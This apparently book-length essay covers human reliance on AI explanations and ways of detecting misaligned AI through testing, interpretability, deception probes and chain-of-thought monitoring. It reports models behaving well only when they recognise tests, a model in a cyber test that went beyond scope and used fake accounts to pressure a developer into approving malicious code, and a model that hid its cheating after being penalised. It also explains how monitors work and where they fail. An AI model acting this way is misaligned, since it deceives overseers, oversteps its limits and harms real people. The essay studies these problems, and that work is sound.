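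*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta was right half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. They varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation written by GPT-4o, links to sources, both or neither. Every question had only two possible answers, so the results give $d$ and $f$ directly.

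| What came with the answer | Wrong answers corrected ($d$) | Right answers spoiled ($f$) | $d/f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | 0.66 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 0.79 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 1.20 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 1.15 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Participants rated its justification at 5.5 out of 7 on average in both cases, so they couldn't use its perceived quality to judge whether to believe the answer. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a right answer with no sources, 71% wanted to ask one if it gave no explanation, compared with 28% if it did.

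Sources raised $d$ and lowered $f$, as a useful aid should. But even with sources, these participants would do better than the AI alone only if the AI were right less than about 54% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary work, because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, and the comparison between explanations and sources is more informative.

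Some of the false explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil and then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People caught more mistakes when the explanation was inconsistent like this. If better models contradict themselves less often, readers will lose one of their few clues that an answer is wrong.

A more recent experiment produced results more favorable to explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online workers judge an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. For each of eight claims, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI gave reasons for its verdict, reasons for its uncertainty, or no explanation beyond a percentage. All participants could click to open the two documents behind the verdict.

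*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that explanations didn't increase overreliance in this experiment. Participants in every condition found the documents the most useful information. They opened the documents less often when they had an explanation, but consulted them when the explanation seemed weak or flawed.

The study's design may explain why its results differed from those of the Theta experiment. Theta's sources were links to outside websites, which participants clicked on less than 30% of the time, while the fact-checkers had the documents on the same screen. The fact-checkers could also ask for more research instead of having to give an answer of their own.

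People with access to evidence can still miss an AI's mistakes if they use the evidence badly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but overreliance on the chatbot persisted. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Others stopped after finding one source that agreed, or sided with the chatbot when sources conflicted.

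### When an answer is cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. This theory fits most of the results above.

Their clearest example is a maze that an AI says has a way through. Without an explanation, the user must trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI highlights its path, she can trace it in a few seconds. If the path runs through a wall, she knows the explanation is wrong and can look for another route.

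Tracing the path can produce a very high $d/f$, because someone who checks carefully will almost never reject a valid path. So this kind of explanation can remain useful even when the AI is right 99% of the time. By contrast, a buyer can't work out what an apartment is worth from knowing that a model adds $350,000 per bathroom, and a doctor can't establish whether a patient has pneumonia from a heatmap on an X-ray.

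Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. Those five tasks were mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia and two kinds of multiple-choice test. In 21 of the other 24 results, the person and the AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

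This pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The results were already available when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks differed in many other ways. A stronger test would keep the task and the AI the same and vary only how easy the answer is to check.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025), 125 people received a language model's solutions to maths problems, either as an ordinary chain of thought or in one of three interactive formats. The interactive formats significantly improved performance. People using the fastest one, a graph of the reasoning, took 57.9 seconds on average, compared with 64.7 for plain text. At about seven seconds per problem, someone who has to check 200 solutions to correct one mistake would save about 23 minutes.

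On this theory, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was false, but a reader can still use it to check the sum.

Many answers can't be checked the way a highlighted path through the maze can. If the AI reports that the maze has no way through, showing one blocked path doesn't rule out the others. A report that a program has no security flaws is hard to check for the same reason. When a judge has to decide a defendant's case, no one can yet verify a prediction that the defendant will reoffend. Better explanations from more capable AI won't change that, although such AI may find arguments people can check for some answers they now have to take on trust.

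### A diagnostician better than its reviewers

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that uses a simulated panel of clinical experts (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes how the system is evaluated. It gets a short summary of a real case, then asks questions and orders medical tests until it commits to a diagnosis. A second program supplies the findings, inventing realistic ones where the case report has none, and a third scores the diagnosis.

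According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Suppose one of these physicians reviewed the system's diagnoses on 100 complex cases. At 83% accuracy, the system would get about 17 wrong, and $d/f$ would have to exceed 4.9 for the review to improve accuracy. If the physician corrected 36% of the errors, matching the physicians' overall score, that would fix about six. The review would then do harm if the physician also changed more than six of the 83 right diagnoses to wrong ones. Even 36% may be too optimistic, because the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder than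 average for people too. The physician would also have to accept dozens of diagnoses that he or she wouldn't have reached alone.

A persuasive explanation would make it easier for a physician to accept the AI's recommendations, but the physician would then add little. Fok and Weld ask whether a system that is better than people should work alone in such cases. They call it naive to think that people are overseeing an AI when explanations have led them to trust it blindly.

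A better role for the doctor is to verify the AI's diagnosis. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare infection can still recognise a positive laboratory culture for it. So the most useful explanation might be a short list of the findings that confirm the diagnosis and the test that would rule it out. When no available test can settle the question, the doctor still has to judge whether the AI's reasons sound right.

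Nobody has yet measured how well physicians reviewing MAI-DxO's work would catch its mistakes. The study tested the system and the physicians separately, compared the system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, and didn't measure patients' outcomes. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a hospital study comparing the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. That would show whether the system or the physicians are more accurate with real patients, but not how many of the system's mistakes a reviewing physician would catch.

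### Costly mistakes and other readers

The formula counts all errors alike, which is often wrong. If missing a bad output costs $M$ and spoiling a good one costs $S$, the reviewer is worth having when

$$\frac{d}{f}>\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{S}{M}.$$

Software that calculates chemotherapy doses might be right 99% of the time. If a pharmacist questions a correct dose, the patient may wait an hour while a colleague checks it, but missing an overdose could kill the patient. If the overdose is 99 times as bad as the delay, the ratio needed falls from 99 to 1, so the pharmacist need only be as likely to question a wrong dose as a correct one. Reviewers who can ask for a second look, as Warren's participants could, are much easier to justify than reviewers who must replace the AI's answer with their own.

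$d$ and $f$ can also change as the AI improves. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct outputs in a row may stop looking closely, and the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot. Experiments with a dozen cases or fewer provide little evidence about either effect.

These findings also concern people judging one case at a time, and Fok and Weld explicitly leave debugging and auditing out of their theory. An engineer who looked through a thousand heatmaps from the biased pneumonia model would probably notice the highlighted bones and could retrain the model before any clinician used it. Clinicians in a hospital department might also notice if they compared cases over several months. Similarly, in the field study of radiologists, those working on lung cancer learned from investigating their disagreements with the AI.

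## Looking inside systems whose aims are in doubt

Checking an AI's answers one at a time can catch a wrong diagnosis but reveals little about the system's aims. Developers look for wrong aims by testing behaviour, for example by giving a model a chance to cheat when nobody seems to be watching. But a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) can behave well until the test is over if it recognises that it is being tested. Models seem to get better at recognising tests as they become more capable. This is the main argument that people will need interpretability more as AI advances.

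### What a passed test is worth

In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a pattern associated with recognising a test in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes while it works on an input. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

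A little probability shows how much a tester loses. Suppose she thinks a model has a probability $\pi$ of being misaligned. A misaligned model recognises her test with probability $r$ and then passes. If it doesn't recognise the test, the test exposes it with probability $c$. It therefore passes with probability $1-(1-r)c$. If well-aligned models always pass, the probability that a model is misaligned after it has passed is

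$$\frac{\pi\,[1-(1-r)c]}{\pi\,[1-(1-r)c]+(1-\pi)}.$$

The table uses $\pi=10\%$ and $c=90\%$ as an illustration.

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the tester has learned nothing. More tests help if the model recognises each one independently of the others. At a 90% recognition rate, 20 passes in a row would bring the probability of misalignment down to 1.7%. But a team's tests tend to resemble one another, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise most of them. This problem adds to the ordinary statistical limits of testing, and a larger sample doesn't solve it.

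A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily have bad aims, since a well-aligned model may notice the same clues. But models with good and bad aims then behave the same way, which makes them hard to tell apart.

A dispute from 2026 depends on this point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

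Newer models behaved better in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the newer models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict different behaviour once the models are in use.

### An MRI for AI

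Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for looking inside AI systems in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that training could unintentionally give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and that behaviour is poor evidence about deceit because a deceiver controls how it behaves. He compares testing for deceit by talking to a model with asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it.

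Amodei also thinks opacity makes it hard to show that the danger is real. Nobody had found deceitful reasoning in a model outside the laboratory, so the debate rested on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others ridiculous. He wants a test like an MRI scan that developers would run on a model before release to look for a wide range of faults, and again after trying to fix them.

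His optimism came from progress on a specific obstacle. Anthropic's researchers explained the seemingly unrelated functions of single neurons by superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations $h$ as a sum

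$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present. The training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises using many features at once, in the hope that each remaining feature will stand for one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

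He admits that a list of concepts doesn't by itself make anyone safer. As evidence that interpretability has practical value, he describes an exercise in which one group at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and other groups tried to find it. The fault was a hidden goal of exploiting graders' biases. Several groups found it, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The one group that failed could see neither the model's inner workings nor its training data, so we can't tell from the exercise which kind of access mattered more.

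Amodei describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. He would bet on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Amodei also favours export controls on chips to China, partly because a lead would give interpretability more time. Anthropic would benefit from some of this, and he says it hopes to make money from interpretability where customers will pay for explanations. The argument about deceit is sound regardless of who makes it, but it shows only that a working scan would be valuable.

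### The pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had already doubted that the field would ever reliably detect a deceptive AI. At the end of 2025, he and his team announced that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They thought that near-complete understanding was still far out of reach, but that partial understanding had already been useful.

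The team's main lesson came from sparse autoencoders, on which they had spent much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations and how few features it needed. These scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant in practice. The features often did disappointingly on practical tasks. For instance, the team had expected a classifier built from readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

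The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable problems where success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. One such task is to reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. The researchers use the simplest method that solves the task, even if it involves no interpretability.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and that the outcome had been foreseeable. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the retreat. He argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity about deep questions, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. He was mainly criticising the wider field, which he thought had stopped even trying for the kind of understanding that could solve misalignment. Nanda answered that most progress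 comes in small steps, and that researchers can greatly reduce the risk without solving the whole problem.

The Sonnet 4.5 case supports Nanda, because Anthropic's researchers exposed a failing test while understanding very little of the model. But they knew what they were looking for. A list of proxy tasks covers only problems that someone has already thought of, whereas a complete account of a network would also include unforeseen ones. Ngo's side can fairly argue that people should worry most about unforeseen problems, but it hasn't shown that a complete account is possible.

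### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one chosen property in a network's activations. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive answers, record the activations for each, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for deceptive answers and close to 0 for honest ones. The person using it sees one number, and learns whether the activity resembles the deceptive examples but not what the model is trying to achieve.

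Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, built probes of this kind for the language model Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. It trained them on simple examples, then tried them on more realistic scenarios, such as one in which the model conceals insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. Trying a probe on situations unlike its training examples is the main test of whether it detects deception or something that merely accompanied deception in those examples, such as talk about money.

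Apollo still considered the performance too weak for a robust defence, perhaps because false alarms would far outnumber real ones if deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be real. That may be good enough for choosing which answers to examine more closely.

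Probes also depend on labeled examples in which researchers know the model was deceptive. Researchers mostly get these by instructing a model to lie or staging a scenario. They can't easily establish whether a probe trained on staged lies would respond to a model that had developed its own reasons for lying, because nobody has a collection of such cases.

### Features and circuits

Feature and circuit analysis can show a person the steps between a question and an answer, rather than just a score. A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they influence each other. Amodei mentions circuits for planning a rhyme before the model writes the line. An auditor who found a circuit leading from "this is a test" to "refuse to cheat" would learn much more than one who knew only that a probe had been triggered.

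Researchers test such an account by altering the model's features, as they did with the Texas and California features. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A successful intervention shows that a feature affects the output, but the explanation may still be incomplete because the network may have other paths to the same result. This matters more to someone who wants assurance that no path leads to sabotage than to someone explaining how the model found a state capital. When Amodei wrote, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand. He expected a model to contain millions and hoped to automate the search for them.

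### Turning internal states into words

Several research groups have tried to describe a model's internal state in ordinary language. In late 2025, researchers trained language models, called activation oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An auditor can ask an oracle whether the other model has a secret goal without first building a probe for that goal. The oracles could recover information that researchers had trained into a model but that did not appear in the text the model was reading. They matched or beat the best other method on three of four tasks.

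Natural language autoencoders, from 2026, don't need prepared questions. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A good reconstruction proves that the words carry information about the internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises the objection that a description can identify an activation without explaining it, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book. Either method can also produce fluent but false text, so an auditor should check a surprising description by some other means, such as an intervention.

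A model can also describe its own internal state, and in 2025 Anthropic researchers tested the accuracy of such reports. They inserted the activity pattern for a known concept into a running model, then asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. Because they had chosen the concept, they could check the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models at the task, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. So models have some access to their own workings, but an auditor who relied on their reports would miss most of the inserted concepts.

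### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is the easiest of these sources to use, because any reader can follow it. A model may write in it that it intends to cheat. In 2025, OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. A second model that read the chain of thought caught 95% of a common type of cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions and output.

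In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, is faithful by adding hints to questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1's did 39% of the time. In most of these cases, then, the chain of thought left out at least part of the reason the model chose its answer.

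A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later used hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, and the written reasoning nearly always showed that a model had used the hint. The chain of thought therefore seems much more trustworthy for tasks that a model can't do without it. As models improve, they will be able to do more tasks without writing down the steps, but they will also attempt harder tasks that still require it.

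How developers train a model also affects how reliably its chain of thought shows what it is doing. When OpenAI's researchers penalised the cheating model for writing about cheating, it learned to mention cheating less but still cheated. Many researchers have since urged developers not to train models to produce reasoning that looks good. Developers who follow this advice have to accept that some transcripts will contain objectionable reasoning.

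### Can people understand what networks learn?

All these methods assume that people can understand how a network works. In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi named this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism and argued that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. The principle is a conjecture, and it might hold for only some of what networks learn.

Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher who thinks networks are easier to read than people believed, offers the most optimistic recent evidence. His essay argues against superposition, the idea that led researchers to build sparse autoencoders. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network stored the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now reports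 that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure they described.

He then retrained the model with later improvements in network design, keeping the data and network size the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of neurons were now easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated things together instead.

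He argues that many neurons in language models that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron's jobs were unrelated. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), the famous neuron for cats and cars has a simpler explanation, which is that it responds to a V shape they share.

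If Cammarata is right, researchers can study neurons directly and skip the second network, which removes one source of error. The retraining experiment is good evidence about image models. His figures for language models are less certain because they depend on the threshold for counting weak activity and on what counts as a single job. He also says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture.

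There are more general reasons for optimism. Networks learn from the same world as people, and language models learn from human writing, so it isn't surprising that many of their features match human concepts. A network also has to find regularities that hold beyond its training examples, and people's concepts often track the same ones.

The first objection to looking inside these systems is that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being readable. Researchers also notice the features they can name, which may make the whole network seem easier to understand than it is. A system that outperforms people may do so using concepts people lack. Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's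 *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He doesn't think it is inevitable, since other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, might break such solutions into pieces people can manage.

Auditors need less explanation than physicists do, because they could find out whether a model is hiding something without understanding how it designs a protein, provided that hiding something leaves a recognisable trace. Such a trace is more likely because deception is a human concept that appears constantly in the text models learn from. It would be less likely if a model's misleading behaviour came from many small habits, none of which amounted to an intention to deceive.

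### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a developer argues that its models are safe when nobody can fully interpret them. Its eight claims about misalignment include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in several of the remaining cases. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

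METR reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

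The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR (2026) had already raised this criticism in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement then was over the possibility that test awareness weakened the company's alignment assessment.

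METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. The probability of a catastrophe is roughly the probability that a model is misaligned, times the probability that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, times the probability that nobody would stop it. Suppose these are 10%, 1% and 50%. The product is 0.05%, and it would stay low even if the estimate of misalignment were badly wrong. If better capabilities raise the second probability to 50%, the product becomes 2.5%, fifty times as high, although the model's aims and the safeguards are no worse. The only ways to lower it are better evidence about aims, better safeguards, or less capable models.

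METR's later work suggests that the second number is rising and getting harder to estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

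Evidence about AI systems' aims isn't yet good enough to rely on. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, which allows more time but doesn't show whether their models would try to undermine human control.

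Interpretability could supply some of the missing evidence, because an internal check may detect misalignment that a behavioural test misses. In the earlier example, a model that always recognises tests still has a 10% chance of being misaligned after it passes. An internal check that catches half of such misaligned models, with no false alarms, would reduce this to about 5% for a model that passes both. But the developer has to know that the check catches half. For now, the developer would measure this by planting wrong aims in models and counting how many the check finds, but a wrong aim that arises by itself in training may look different internally.

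## Explanations that machines check and no person reads

A check on a model's internal state doesn't have to produce anything a person can follow. A probe outputs one number, and software could block an answer based on that number alone. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, takes this idea much further. Its researchers think that our failure to understand neural networks is at the root of the alignment problem, but they don't think a person has to do the understanding.

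Some researchers do not aim for explanations that people can read, because the models are too large. For a model with a trillion parameters, they hope for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters of its own, which nobody could read. An automatic search would build this explanation while the model trains, much as training finds the model's weights. Software would then use the explanation to estimate, for instance, how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes the approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

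### From proofs to best guesses

The strictest explanation a machine can check is a mathematical proof. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a list. They then wrote several proofs, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy for the model.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a trade-off the researchers found between the length of a proof and how good a bound it gives on a network's accuracy. A proof that runs through every possible input gives the best bound but is very long. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, it would cover about 16.8 million cases. At the other extreme, a trivial proof shows that the accuracy is at least 0%. To get a useful bound from a compact proof, the researchers had to use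 what they knew about how the network worked, so that one step could cover many inputs. A better explanation allows a shorter proof of the same bound, so proof length gives a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on anyone finding the explanation satisfying.

ARC supported this work but doesn't expect proofs to scale to large networks, because the bounds get looser as the proofs get shorter. A proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts of the network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Suppose an image model has a neuron that detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. Proving that the later neuron responds to curves would require ruling out a third neuron that cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers usually assume that there is no such neuron until somebody finds one.

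A heuristic explanation is a best estimate of a model's behaviour that takes account of whatever structure the search has found and treats the rest as random. Mathematicians reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate unless someone discovers a pattern. When ARC applied the method to the network that finds the largest number, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

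The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer explains this as a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, a researcher may not use a low average error on 100 random inputs to infer that the model's average error is low overall. The ban is aimed at deception, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also do well on those 100 inputs.

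### Counting surprise

If no person judges an explanation, something else has to. ARC's proposal, surprise accounting, measures how surprising the behaviour still is once the explanation is available, and charges the explanation for its own coincidences. An event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit. The score is

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation},$$

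and lower is better.

ARC's post works through a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines the two results. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered among them. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs counts as a coin flip, for a total of 256 bits. Knowing that the last gate is an OR makes the outputs easier to predict, because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Specifying the OR adds one bit, since the gate might have been an AND.

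The NOT gates follow a pattern too. In the layer nearest the inputs, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other half has none in the corresponding position. In later layers, the two halves match. Any of the 15 pairs could have broken the pattern, so specifying it takes 15 bits. By itself, the pattern makes the halves only slightly more likely to disagree, raising the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%.

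Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Describing this pattern takes seven bits for seven pairs. Together with the NOT pattern, it means the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left in the behaviour | Total bits |
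|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT pattern brings almost no net gain until the last step uses it, so a search that took only immediate gains might miss the full explanation.

The score also shows when to stop looking for a better explanation. If the total surprise is as low as the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour, nothing suggests that a better one exists. For a network that has memorised unrelated facts, a list of those facts may be good enough. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes surprise accounting as still informal, with many details missing.

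### Where the programme stands

The *AlgZoo* networks show how hard it is to fully understand even tiny networks. Several of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's explanation of a 10-parameter network for lists of two numbers was about 40 bits long and correctly gave the network's error rate as about 1 in 13,000. The researchers understood this network well enough to write a version by hand that never makes a mistake. They more or less understand one with 32 parameters. In a 432-parameter network, they worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons do, but couldn't use this to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy well.

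During 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which was to estimate a network's behavior more accurately than random sampling can (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They calculate how each layer changes the known distribution of inputs, tracking averages, correlations and finer statistics, without running any input through the network.

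For a network $n$ neurons wide and a small enough target error $\varepsilon$, the method's running time grows as $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer outputs. This matters for safety testing because testers need an enormous number of trials without a failure to rule out very rare failures, while an estimate from the weights might not need any trials.

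But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) calls the result part of a "base case" and expects the step to trained networks to be much more difficult. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since opened a contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding learned structure and using it to improve an estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the most ambitious version about a 10% chance of success before AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete.

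### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become so sceptical of the plan. He puts the chance of the ambitious version working at roughly zero.

His main worry is about facts that a model has picked up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", and no analysis of the network will explain why, because the reason lies in American history. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if the search for explanations can take anything as given, it could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and a deceptive model would look exactly like that.

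He also doubts that the search would look in the right place. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the model's motives. Other facts are naturally explained by what people or machines are trying to do. For example, a shop has food on its shelves because competent employees want it there. But if the search is allowed to explain an AI guard's success by saying that the AI is competent and wants to protect a diamond, it can't distinguish an honest guard from one that has tampered with the cameras.

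One ARC researcher conceded in reply that no realistic application could avoid the problem of learned facts. By 2026, ARC had a more ambitious plan to explain everything the network computes and take only facts about the outside world from data. The search would be biased towards simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes up very little space in a model, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search would have to derive it from something simpler. Winer adds that it's safe to learn about the world from samples because nobody has optimised the world to fool us, whereas training may have optimised a model to do so.

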